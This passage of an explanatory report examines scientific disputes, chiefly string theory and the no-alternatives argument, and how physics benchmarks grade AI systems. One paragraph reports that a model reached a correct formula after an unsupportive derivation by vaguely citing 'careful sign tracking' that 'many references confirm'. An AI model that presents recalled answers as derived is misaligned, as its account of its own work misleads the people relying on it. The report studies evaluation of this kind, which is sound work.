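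The main interpretations of quantum mechanics broadly agree on what every experiment will show. A physicist who believes in many worlds and one who prefers Copenhagen do the same calculation and expect the same detector reading, so a correct prediction isn't evidence for one interpretation over the other.

Spontaneous-collapse theories are an exception. They slightly change the basic equation of quantum mechanics, so that the wavefunction sometimes collapses without any measurement. Experimenters can look for effects of this change, and so far they have found none. A dispute that looks untestable may also turn out to have a testable part. In the 1960s John Bell showed that if particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and only their immediate surroundings can influence them, then some predictions of quantum mechanics must be wrong. Later experiments ruled that combination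 out. In Gibney's survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the remaining approaches. They may be right about collapse theories, but it is hard to see how an experiment could separate two interpretations that share every prediction.

String theorists and their critics disagree about how much the theory's consistency checks count as evidence. A clear experimental signal of strings would impress both camps, but another successful consistency check would barely change either side's view.

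**A disputed proof.** Mathematicians have very strict standards of proof, but they can still disagree about whether an argument meets them. The abc conjecture is about sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The prime numbers that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The total is usually smaller than this product, but here it is larger. According to the conjecture, much larger totals are even rarer, and for any fixed power above 1, only finitely many sums have a total larger than the product raised to that power.

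In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, based on his own large theory. Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, later identified a step that they believe fails. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A Kyoto journal published his papers in 2021, but most outside experts were not persuaded. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, still online in August 2026, describes a stalemate in which most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed. The Kyoto mathematician Benjamin Collas is organising a research year for 2027 and 2028 for specialists in the wider subject, including approaches that avoid the disputed theory.

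A computer check could do more. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify step by step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with the help of the company's AI system Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof about a day later, after running several independent checking programs. They also confirmed that the statement he proved matched the library's definition of the hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize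 for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

If someone formalized Mochizuki's full argument in Lean and it passed the check, the dispute would be over. A failure would be harder to interpret, because his supporters could blame the translation. A different proof of the abc conjecture would give test makers the reference answer they need, but it would not show whether Mochizuki's argument was sound.

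### Two disputes outside physics

Disputes in other sciences often combine several of these causes. In consciousness science, supporters of global workspace theory think a person becomes aware of something when the brain broadcasts it to many regions at once. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect each other as a whole, even if the system performs no task. Their theory implies that some very simple devices could be slightly conscious. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and others in the field defended the theory.

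Part of this dispute is about data, since the theories predict different patterns of brain activity, and rival camps have designed experiments together to compare them. The rest is about standards of evidence. Researchers usually ask people whether they saw a faint image, then look for brain activity that correlates with the answer. They can't check a proposed sign of consciousness this way in a newborn baby or an octopus. More recordings could show that a theory is wrong about human brains, but researchers would still have to argue about whether a successful theory applies to anything that can't report its experience.

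The cause of Alzheimer's disease is a more ordinary scientific question, and better evidence could answer much of it. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Genetic evidence supports this well, because rare mutations that alter amyloid production cause the disease unusually early. But many old people have large amyloid deposits and no dementia, and deposits of a second protein, tau, correlate more closely with the severity of symptoms. Some researchers therefore think that amyloid is only one contributor, or that inflammation or other damage matters more in the common form of the disease.

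Drugs that remove amyloid have narrowed the dispute without ending it. In the main trial of one such drug, lecanemab, patients' scores on an 18-point dementia scale worsened by an average of 1.21 points over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points for patients on a placebo. Supporters of the hypothesis point out that removing amyloid slowed the decline by 27%. Sceptics point out that the difference is less than half a point and that the treated patients still declined. Trials that start treatment before symptoms appear should be more informative, since sceptics would find a large benefit hard to explain. A poor result would be only limited evidence against the hypothesis, because supporters could still argue that treatment had started too late.

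## What exactly is disputed about string theory?

In 2010 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger ended a lecture on black holes by giving string theory a report card, including an A for inspiring pure mathematics and a B for inspiring other areas of physics. He claimed that anyone with some knowledge of string theory would roughly agree with his grades, but that people would still disagree about whether they amounted to a pass or a fail. He added that string theory was the only student in the class, so failing it would mean shutting the school down.

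*Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics*, a historical study of the controversy, compares the reactions of two bloggers. Lubos Motl, a fierce supporter of string theory, agreed with everything Strominger had said. Peter Woit, one of the best-known critics, accepted the grades but objected to the remark about the school. If string theory failed, he wrote, physicists would just have to try other ideas. The study finds the same pattern in several other arguments about the theory. Both sides want roughly the same things from a theory of quantum gravity and largely agree on what string theorists have achieved, but they disagree about how promising those achievements make the theory.

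### What both sides accept

String theory's value to mathematics is not disputed. Even Woit, a critic of the theory, has praised the healthy exchange it started between mathematicians and physicists. The counting of curves on the quintic threefold is a good example of that exchange.

Both sides also take the theory's dualities seriously. Two theories are dual when they look different but describe the same physics, so physicists can sometimes turn a hard calculation in one into an easy calculation in the other. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed the most famous example. One theory describes gravity in anti-de Sitter space, a type of universe with a negative cosmological constant. The other describes particles on the boundary of that universe, without gravity. Polchinski ranked the duality between gravity and such particle theories with Maxwell's discovery that light consists of electricity and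 magnetism.

Nobody has proved Maldacena's proposal in full. The physicist Lee Smolin, who once worked on string theory and became a critic, accepts that there is evidence for something like it, but says only the full version would establish a good quantum theory of gravity. Polchinski replied that physicists understand much more than they can rigorously prove, because they rely on calculation and cross-checking. Even a proof would not directly apply to our universe, because the proposal concerns spacetimes with a negative cosmological constant and ours appears to be positive.

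String theory's other famous success concerns black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole has an entropy *S*, which for an ordinary black hole is a quarter of its surface area measured in squares of the Planck length. An entropy of *S* implies about e^*S* different internal states, but general relativity does not indicate what those states could be. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the states of one type of black hole, and their count agreed with the area formula.

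Critics accept the calculation but think it shows less than string theorists claim. It describes black holes that exist in five dimensions and carry as much charge as their mass allows, unlike any that astronomers have found. The philosopher Erik Curiel points out that nobody has observed the radiation Hawking predicted, so the calculation compares one theory with another. Carlo Rovelli, who helped develop loop quantum gravity, calls the result a partial success and says his own theory has had one too. The string theorist Michael Duff thinks solving such an old problem shows that the field is on the right track. Aaron Bergman, another defender, argues more modestly that string theory is a theory of quantum gravity, even if it turns out to be the wrong one for our universe.

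### What remains in dispute

One dispute is whether string theory's success as a tool counts in favour of it as a description of nature. Rovelli thinks it doesn't, because physicists have put so much effort into string theory that it would be strange if none of their techniques were useful elsewhere. The string theorist Clifford Johnson thinks that physicists learn what the theory can do from its applications, and that this makes it more promising as a theory of gravity. But he allows that the quantum gravity it describes might not be that of our universe.

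String theorists and their critics both want a consistent theory, but they disagree about whether only one exists. John Schwarz, one of string theory's founders, argued in 1998 that string theorists had found the only mathematical structure that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, so it "must almost certainly be correct". Richard Feynman had earlier doubted that there was only one consistent theory, objecting that getting rid of infinities was not enough to single out string theory.

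The number of solutions is a harder problem for string theorists. In the mid-1980s they knew of five consistent string theories, and some hoped to calculate every constant of nature from the theory alone. They now think the equations have an enormous number of solutions, each with its own particles and forces. The figure usually given is 10⁵⁰⁰, which Polchinski called a stand-in because the real count is so uncertain. Numbers this large arise because the choices multiply. A curled-up shape with 500 independent features and ten possible settings for each would have 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

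This helps explain why Ferko and Greenberg disagreed about how adjustable string theory is. According to Polchinski, general principles completely fix the equations, but physicists can still choose among the solutions. Woit, quoted in *Data vs theory*, argues that so many solutions probably match every experiment so far that physicists could predict almost any result they liked for the next one. If existing data ruled out all but one solution in every 10²⁰⁰, there would still be 10³⁰⁰ left.

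String theorists disagree about how to respond. In 2003 Leonard Susskind suggested that all the solutions might exist in different regions of a much larger universe. We would then live in a region where the cosmological constant is small because galaxies and life could not form in most of the others. Strominger had no logical objection to this kind of reasoning but didn't expect to learn anything interesting from it. At a string theory conference in 2005, the chair of a panel asked whether physicists of the year 3000 would explain the cosmological constant this way or from fundamental physics. The panel split evenly, while the audience voted against Susskind's approach by about four to one.

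Physicists aren't certain that string theory has a solution with a positive cosmological constant, which would make a universe's expansion accelerate, as ours does. Shamit Kachru and three colleagues described a way to construct such solutions in 2003, and many physicists accepted it. Other string theorists have questioned whether every step of the construction works. In 2018 Vafa and his co-authors conjectured that string theory allows no stable solutions of this kind. If they are right, dark energy must change over time, so better maps of the universe's expansion could provide evidence against one side of this dispute. Changing dark energy wouldn't confirm string theory, though, because many other theories allow it.

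The most public dispute is about testing. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, the cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014) asked what evidence would persuade a theory's supporters to abandon it, and argued that a theory is not scientific if no evidence would. Their example was supersymmetry, an idea central to string theory that implies every known particle has an undiscovered partner. If experimenters don't find the partners, supporters can always say they are too heavy for the current machine to produce. Woit welcomed the article in a blog post of the same name and complained that prominent theorists refuse to accept evidence against ideas they cherish.

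String theorists reply that a test can be possible without being practical. According to Scientific American's *Is String Theory Science?*, the Nobel laureate David Gross told a 2015 meeting in Munich that strings are detectable in principle, and that it was "absurd" to call the theory unscientific because nobody can test it yet. Polchinski (2016) argued in *Why trust a theory?* that testing is difficult because the Planck length is so small, which would be true under any other theory. His argument applies to every theory of quantum gravity, so it gives no reason to prefer string theory to the others.

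In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) argues that string theory has already failed several tests. He lists predictions of a negative cosmological constant, changes to Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, and supersymmetric partners light enough for the collider to produce. None of these was found. Finding them would have raised confidence in string theory, so he thinks not finding them must lower it.

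Rovelli is right that the absence of a predicted signal should lower belief in string theory, but the size of the drop depends on how strongly the theory predicted the signal. Suppose someone gives string theory a probability of 50% and thinks the signal can't occur if the theory is false. If string theory made the signal 90% likely, its absence should cut their belief to about 9%. If the theory made it only 10% likely, their belief should fall to about 47%. Polchinski treated large extra dimensions and large strings as the optimistic scenario, so he would presumably put their likelihood nearer 10% than 90%. The calculation doesn't show whether he or Rovelli correctly remembers what string theorists used to expect.

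### Dawid's case for evidence without experiments

Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, visited Berkeley in the late 1990s and wondered why so many string theorists there trusted a theory that had no experimental support, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*. In a 2013 book, he identified three arguments behind their confidence and claimed that they can give a theory real support.

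Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defines non-empirical confirmation as confirmation by evidence of a kind that the theory could not predict. For example, string theory does not predict whether physicists who look for a rival theory will find one. If their failure to find one supports string theory, that support is non-empirical.

That failure is the basis of his no-alternatives argument. Physicists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem, and their lack of success suggests that few exist. The meta-inductive argument is based on the field's track record. If earlier theories in particle physics also lacked rivals and later passed their tests, a new theory in the same position is more likely to pass its own. The third argument is about unexpected explanations. Researchers developed string theory for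 other purposes, and it later accounted for the entropy of certain black holes.

All three arguments depend on there being only a few possible theories. If thousands of theories could solve one problem, physicists would have no reason to expect the one they happened to find to solve others as well, whereas if only one theory were possible, it would have to solve them all. So when a theory unexpectedly explains something else, that is a sign that there may be few possible theories.

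Dawid concedes that each argument is weak alone. Physicists may have found no rival to string theory because they weren't clever enough. The success of earlier theories supports string theory only if string theory resembles them. An unexpected explanation may come from a deeper link between two problems that has nothing to do with strings. But he thinks each argument can offset weaknesses in the others. For instance, if theories without known rivals have usually succeeded, physicists were probably not just bad at finding rivals.

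Ellis and Silk accused Dawid of moving the goalposts. They wrote that physicists can't know that there are no alternatives, and that gravity may differ so much from the other forces that no theory unifying them is needed. Rovelli adds that every theory lacks rivals under suitable assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity also call their theory the only game in town, because they start from different assumptions. String theorists can fairly answer that loop quantum gravity doesn't try to unify gravity with the other forces. But the argument then depends on whether unification is necessary, which is also disputed.

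The track record is also not clear-cut. Dawid's favourite example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted for decades before experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) gives a counterexample, a theory called SU(5) that unified three of the four forces. It was elegant, grew out of well-tested physics, and had no rival of comparable appeal, but experimenters didn't find the proton decay it predicted. Anyone who uses the track record must decide which past theories resemble string theory, and different choices give very different success rates. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls it awkward even to count the Standard Model and general relativity among theories that physicists first accepted for lack of an alternative.

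Some of the dispute comes from the word "confirmation". To most physicists, a confirmed theory is one that experiments have established. Dawid uses the term in the Bayesian sense, in which evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory at all more probable, even if only from 1% to 1.1%. Ellis and Silk took him to be saying that physicists should treat string theory as valid, but Dawid says that non-empirical confirmation is never conclusive and that a theory still needs experiments.

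The dispute is partly about words, but it is also about what Dawid's arguments can show. At the Munich meeting, Gross said that to have confidence in a theory meant "I will continue to work on it". The philosopher Peter Achinstein told him this was a low standard. Ellis was pleased with the outcome, because he understood Gross to mean that Dawid's criteria can justify working on string theory but can't validate it. Dawid thinks his arguments can also show that a theory is probably viable, meaning that its predictions would agree with all the data that could be collected within some range, such as up to a certain energy. Ellis thinks only experimental evidence can raise that probability.

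### How a failed search can raise belief

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) use a mathematical proof to argue that a failed search for rivals to a theory should usually make that theory more credible.

They count another theory as a rival only if it meets the same theoretical requirements, fits the existing data, and predicts something different for future experiments. Nobody knows how many rivals exist, so a physicist has to assign a probability to each possible number. The proof then relies on these assumptions:

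- The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is.
- For a given level of difficulty, more rivals never make a failed search more likely.
- For a given number of rivals, a harder problem never makes a failed search less likely.
- More rivals never make the theory more likely to be right.
- Once the number of rivals is known, the failed search gives no further information about whether the theory is right.

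They also assume that the physicist considers at least two numbers of rivals possible, and that the difference between those numbers affects both how likely the search is to fail and how likely the theory is to be right. A failed search must then raise the probability that the theory is right, though perhaps by very little.

An invented example shows how this works. Ana thinks that a theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many. If it has few, she gives it a 0.6 chance of being right, and if it has many, a 0.1 chance. Before any search, her belief in the theory is therefore

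0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

She expects a search to find nothing with probability 0.9 if there are few rivals and 0.5 if there are many. The overall chance of a failed search is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The case with few rivals contributes 0.45 of that total, so after a failed search she believes that there are few rivals with probability 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. Her belief in the theory rises to

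0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1 ≈ 0.42

Ben agrees with Ana about everything except the search. He thinks physicists would probably miss the rivals even if there were many, so he puts the chance of failure in that case at 0.85.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory before the search | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chance that the search fails if rivals are few | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the search fails if rivals are many | 0.50 | 0.85 |
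| Belief that rivals are few, after a failed search | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Belief in the theory, after a failed search | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Ana and Ben started out equally confident in the theory, saw the same evidence and calculated correctly. Ana now has a modest reason to trust the theory more, and Ben has almost none. They could argue about string theory for years without noticing that their disagreement is about how good physicists are at finding alternatives.

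With only two cases, a single formula gives the increase in belief:

increase = *y*₁*y*₂(*t*₁ − *t*₂)(*f*₁ − *f*₂) / *P*

The subscript 1 stands for few rivals and 2 for many. For each case, *y* is its probability, *t* is the theory's chance of being right, and *f* is the chance that the search fails. *P* is the overall chance of failure. For Ana, the increase is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.70, or about 0.07. For Ben, the last factor in the numerator is 0.05 and *P* is 0.875, so the increase is about 0.007. If any factor in the numerator is zero, the failed search does not change belief.

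Each of the main objections concerns one of these factors. Someone who is certain that every theory has infinitely many rivals sets *y*₁ to zero and learns nothing from the search. Dawid and colleagues answer that this is dogmatic, and that their proof works for anyone who allows some chance that the number is finite. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the increase is significant only if people choose implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities the argument needs are reasonable in a successful field, though it is disputed whether quantum gravity is such a field.

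The philosopher van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, questions the difference between *t*₁ and *t*₂. He asks why a theory's chance of being right should depend on how many rivals it has, since scientists don't choose theories at random. An empiricist who rejects non-empirical evidence has no reason to assume that it does, so van Basshuysen thinks the proof persuades only people who already accept its conclusion.

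This is a serious objection, but van Basshuysen's counterexample is less convincing. He imagines ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which support some background idea. Ruling out one of those five makes the background idea less likely, and he argues that the other four should then fall below their original probability of 0.1. But ruling out one of ten equally likely hypotheses raises each of the others to 1/9. That figure already includes the effect on the background idea, so he counts the same evidence twice when he lowers it.

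Ana and Ben disagree about the difference between *f*₁ and *f*₂, which Dawid and colleagues admit is a weak point. A failed search may mean that the problem is too hard for present-day physicists. Suppose Ana gave this a probability of 0.5. If there were many rivals, physicists would miss them with probability 0.9 if the problem was too hard and 0.1 if it wasn't, which averages to her figure of 0.5. If there were few rivals, the search would fail with probability 0.9 in either case. After the search failed, her belief that the problem is too hard should rise from 0.50 to 0.64, which is more than her belief in the theory would rise. Ben's figure of 0.85 would follow if he had been about 94% sure from the start that the problem was too hard. Dawid and colleagues accept that scientists will choose different values, and suggest using the field's track record to narrow the range. That again raises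 the choice between the Higgs and SU(5).

### What this does to a rubric

A tester who grades an AI system's verdict on string theory has to decide how much weight to give each achievement, so the rubric will favor one side of the dispute even if all its facts are correct.

Suppose one AI system answers that string theory is probably on the right track because it has enriched mathematics and explained the entropy of some black holes. Another answers that we should doubt the theory because experimenters have confirmed none of its distinctive predictions. Strominger and Woit would accept the facts behind both answers. A rubric with three points for mathematical fertility and one for testable predictions gives the first answer 3 out of 4 and the second 1 out of 4. Swapping the points reverses the scores, even though neither system's knowledge of physics has changed.

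The point for fertility is questionable because even Dawid doubts that a theory is more likely to be viable if it leads to new mathematics. A good argument for this would need a hypothesis that explains why viable theories in particular should be fertile, and he doesn't know of one. Mathematicians can learn a lot from imaginary worlds that are more complicated than ours. For example, nineteenth-century physicists proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid that we now know doesn't exist. The historian Helge Kragh told the Munich meeting that people expected the theory's mathematics to keep mathematicians busy for centuries.

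The point for testable predictions also depends on what counts as testable. If physicists must be able to carry out the test now, string theory loses the point because the Planck length is so small, and every other theory that makes predictions only at that scale should lose it too. If a test in principle is enough, Gross would award the point, but Ellis and Silk might still refuse it, because they want to know which result would make supporters abandon the theory.

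Splitting the points equally would still bias the rubric against Ellis. He holds that theoretical virtues can't raise a theory's probability, so on his view fertility should earn no points rather than half of them.

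## How well do AI systems do on the parts of string theory that experts agree about?

Supporters and critics of string theory disagree about what it has achieved, but they mostly agree about what follows from its equations. A critic such as Smolin would probably mark a student's calculation much as Polchinski would have. A tester can therefore set ordinary exam questions about string theory and expect both camps to accept the answers. The scores measure how well a system can work within the theory, but not whether the theory describes nature, because a system that considered string theory false could still get every answer right.

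### Steps that experts leave out

AI systems can be hard to grade even on material that experts agree about, because string theorists leave a lot of their reasoning out of their papers. They skip steps that other experts find obvious or that are hard to write down formally. Yu and colleagues call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that guides people's reasoning but that they rarely spell out. A system may repeat a paper's conclusion without being able to fill in the missing steps.

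Some tacit knowledge is even harder to test. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss a 2014 study of why gravitational-wave physicists ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on knowledge they picked up by talking in closed groups, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models don't have access to such conversations. A test maker can write down the missing step in a derivation and look for it in an answer, but it is much harder to write down what makes specialists ignore a paper.

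Yu and colleagues tested only for missing steps. They wrote twelve questions, each asking for the reasoning behind a statement that physicists often make without explanation. Four are about strings or the surfaces where strings can end. The other eight are about quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, which string theorists use constantly. An answer could earn one point at each of the rubric's five levels, from a correct statement to the bonus for wider understanding.

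### One question in detail

One question is about Chern–Simons theory, which describes particles confined to a flat surface. Each version of the theory is labeled by a whole number *k*, and the task is to explain why a version can be bosonic only if *k* is even. A bosonic theory describes a system made entirely of bosons, which are particles whose spin is a whole number. Fermions, such as electrons, have a spin of 1/2, 3/2 and so on.

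Particles on a flat surface can also have other fractional spins. In this theory, a particle of charge *n* has spin *n*²/(2*k*). Carrying it once around a particle of charge *m* rotates the phase of their shared quantum state by *nm*/*k* of a full turn. A whole number of turns leaves the state unchanged.

| *k* | Charge | Spin | Rotation after circling a particle of charge 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 turn |
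| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 turn (no change) |
| 3 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 turn |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 turn |
| 3 | 3 | 3/2 | 1 turn (no change) |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly calculated that a particle of charge *k* has spin *k*/2, which is a whole number only if *k* is even. From this it rightly concluded that the versions with odd *k* contain a fermion and so can't be bosonic. But it didn't explain why the spin of the particle of charge *k* determines whether the theory can be bosonic. When *k* is 2, the particle of charge 1 has spin 1/4, which isn't a whole number, yet the theory can be bosonic.

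The missing step is that only ordinary, local particles count, meaning those that can be carried around any other particle without changing anything. The particle of charge *k* meets this condition, but the one with spin 1/4 does not. GPT-4.1 therefore got the points for the statement, the concept and the chain of reasoning, but not the point for the unstated step.

Yu and colleagues present an answer from the newer GPT-5.2 as a success because it includes the missing idea, that one has to look for a fermion that leaves every other particle unchanged. But in the passage they quote, GPT-5.2 then picks the particle of charge (*k* + 1)/2. For *k* = 3 that is the particle of charge 2, which changes other particles and isn't a fermion. The correct choice is the particle of charge 3. The criterion for this point requires an explicit demonstration that such a fermion exists, so a stricter grader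 could have withheld the point.

### How the models scored

The table shows the number of questions, out of twelve, on which each model earned each point. DeepSeek-V3.2 appears twice because it answered with and without its extended reasoning mode.

| Model | Correct statement | Chain of reasoning | Unstated step | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
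| Qwen3.5-397B | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (non-thinking) | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly every answer reached the right conclusion, so grading only the conclusions would have shown almost no difference between the models. But the success rate on the unstated step ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-4.1 at 0.25 and GPT-5.2 at 0.58.

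Yu and colleagues also sorted the questions into four types of reasoning. In some questions, a solver can build up the answer step by step, while in others the solver has to start from a condition that the whole theory must satisfy. The questions also differ in whether the solver can keep one picture of the problem throughout. Averaging the published scores of all ten entries gives these results:

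| Type | Questions | What the solver has to do | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local derivation | 4 | Build up the answer within one picture | 3.43 |
| Integration | 3 | Build up the answer by combining pictures | 3.03 |
| Constraint-based | 3 | Apply an overall condition within one picture | 3.03 |
| Conceptual hinge | 2 | Find a new picture, then apply the condition | 2.15 |

One of the two "hinge" questions is about an apparent contradiction in how physicists use the word "anomaly". They say that a symmetry with an anomaly holds in classical physics but fails in quantum physics. Yet they also use anomalies to connect a quantum theory's behaviour at short and long distances, which seems to require the symmetry to survive. The two uses are compatible because the word covers two kinds of anomaly, one that destroys the symmetry and one that leaves it intact but prevents physicists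 from building a force out of it.

Yu and colleagues added a hint to consider whether "anomaly" meant the same thing in both statements. Qwen3.5's score rose from 0 to 4, and they concluded that models often have the knowledge but fail to frame the problem correctly. This is plausible, but the hint reveals much of what the solver was supposed to notice. GPT-4.1's score fell from 3 to 1 with the same hint, so scores on a single question may also be unstable.

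The low average for hinge questions is weak evidence about AI systems in general because it is due to four models (Kimi, Qwen, MiniMax and Nemotron) that averaged 1 point or less on the two questions. The other six entries averaged 3.08, about the same as their 3.06 on constraint-based questions. The published figures also conflict. Qwen3.5 averages 0.5 on the hinge questions in the main results, but its scores in the appendix add up to 2.0. With the appendix figures, the average for all ten entries would be 2.6, still the lowest of the four question types but by a smaller margin.

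### Who did the grading

Yu and colleagues describe the grading only as "expert annotation". They don't say who the graders were, how many there were, or how often two graders agreed. Agreement matters because each question is worth 0.08 of a model's score at each level. If a second grader had rejected GPT-5.2's answer about Chern–Simons theory and one other accepted answer, the model's success rate on the unstated step would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.42. Graders probably have more room to disagree about whether an explanation contains an unstated step than the Yale auditors had when checking definite answers.

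A few disputed marks wouldn't close the eight-question gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is much less certain.

### Letting a program check the answer

A test maker can avoid some of these problems by asking for a formula that a program can check. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, a set of 57 problems, mainly in cosmology and high-energy theory. The model wrote its answer as a short computer function, and a program compared its outputs with those of an expert's function on the same inputs. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, solved 18% of the research-level problems.

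Chung and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the full solutions from A to D. On the research-level problems, it gave an A to 36 of the 55 attempts by another model, o3-mini, although the program accepted only about 8 of them. GPT-4o often could not tell whether two complicated formulas were equal. A comparison with human grades showed that it was unreliable on hard problems, so Chung and colleagues based their main results on the program.

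By October 2026, both the models and the AI judges had improved a great deal. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory that each have an exact formula as the answer. Of these, 33 are about supersymmetry or conformal field theory, which string theorists rely on, though none of the benchmark's eight subject areas is string theory.

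An algebra program first compared each answer with the reference. If the program couldn't confirm a match, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged the answer. GPT-6.1-Sol got all 75 problems right, and twelve models scored above 95%. Some smaller models did much worse, including Qwen3-8B, which scored 46.7%.

The AI judge strongly influenced these scores. The algebra program confirmed only 68% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, so the judge accepted the other 24. This seems reasonable, because the judge agreed with three human experts about correctness 98% of the time in a sample of 60 responses.

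Liu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four kinds. Among the lower-scoring half of the models, 47% of the failures were conceptual. One model, for example, counted each line inside a diagram once, although a line has two ends. Among the higher-scoring half, 23% were conceptual, 22% were calculation errors, and another 23% came from giving a familiar result instead of the one requested. Kimi K3, for example, derived the correct formula for a charge and then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual textbook definition, which the question had ruled out.

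The remaining 32% were failures to follow instructions, such as not putting the final answer in a box. Claude Sonnet 5 lost a mark this way on a correct solution, so some of the scores understate how much physics the models can do.

### What each test can miss

A model can give a correct formula after a bad derivation. One QFT-Bench problem asks for the central charge of a pair of fields, a number that string theorists need to work out how many dimensions a string theory requires. The answer is 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², where λ is a parameter. Claude Opus 4.6 gave this formula, but the last line of its calculation simplifies to a central charge of 2 for every value of λ. It got from that line to the correct formula by citing "careful sign tracking" that "many references confirm", so it had probably recalled the formula rather than derived it.

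Liu and colleagues also used the AI judge to look for correct answers whose derivations didn't support them, and it flagged an average of 7.2% of a model's correct answers. This figure is much less reliable than the accuracy scores, because the judge agreed with the human experts only 73% of the time about whether a derivation supported its answer.

Their check also doesn't look for the unstated steps in Yu and colleagues' rubric, because its instructions tell the judge not to penalise skipped steps unless they involve a contradiction. GPT-4.1's answer about Chern–Simons theory would probably pass, since it lacks the step that makes the argument work but contains no contradiction. A program could easily catch GPT-5.2's mistake, however. A tester could ask for the smallest charge of a fermion that leaves every other particle unchanged when *k* = 3, and the program would accept only 3.

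Three models have scores on both tests. On QFT-Bench, Qwen3.5-397B scored 92.0%, GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 72.0%. GPT-5.2 supplied slightly more of the unstated steps than Qwen3.5 and more than twice as many as GPT-4.1. Three models and twelve questions are too few to show how the two skills are related, but testers shouldn't assume that a model that calculates well can also supply the steps experts leave out.

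### Newer models and research problems

Models newer than those Yu and colleagues tested do very well on calculations closer to current research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists, including five on holography, the field that grew out of Maldacena's duality. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with internet access and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both cases. Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, so the small difference internet access made suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature.

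One holography problem is to find when a measure of a black hole's entanglement with its surroundings stops growing. The problem is set in four dimensions, and a published paper solves a similar one in five. One of that paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers, so they could have missed an invalid derivation. Such a derivation would rarely lead to the right value, though, because they chose answers that are hard to guess. They also ran each model only once under each condition. They first thought Astra had failed several more problems, but then found mistakes in the experts' own solutions.

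Physicists who use these systems in their own research describe them less favourably than the scores suggest. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz found Claude impressively capable but so sloppy that only someone who knew the field could judge its accuracy. *AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026) says language models probably have a broader knowledge of string theory than any single researcher, but reports that a draft produced with AI would have needed heavy revision to become a real paper. These are individual experiences, and some may be out of date because the models have improved quickly.

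When Chandra and colleagues asked AI agents to propose new problems, the agents focused on details that a human might find uninteresting. The researchers couldn't measure this, and they note that physicists only partly agree about which problems are interesting. A benchmark for choosing good problems would therefore need reference answers that physicists might not accept.

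## Can an AI be graded on how it describes a dispute?

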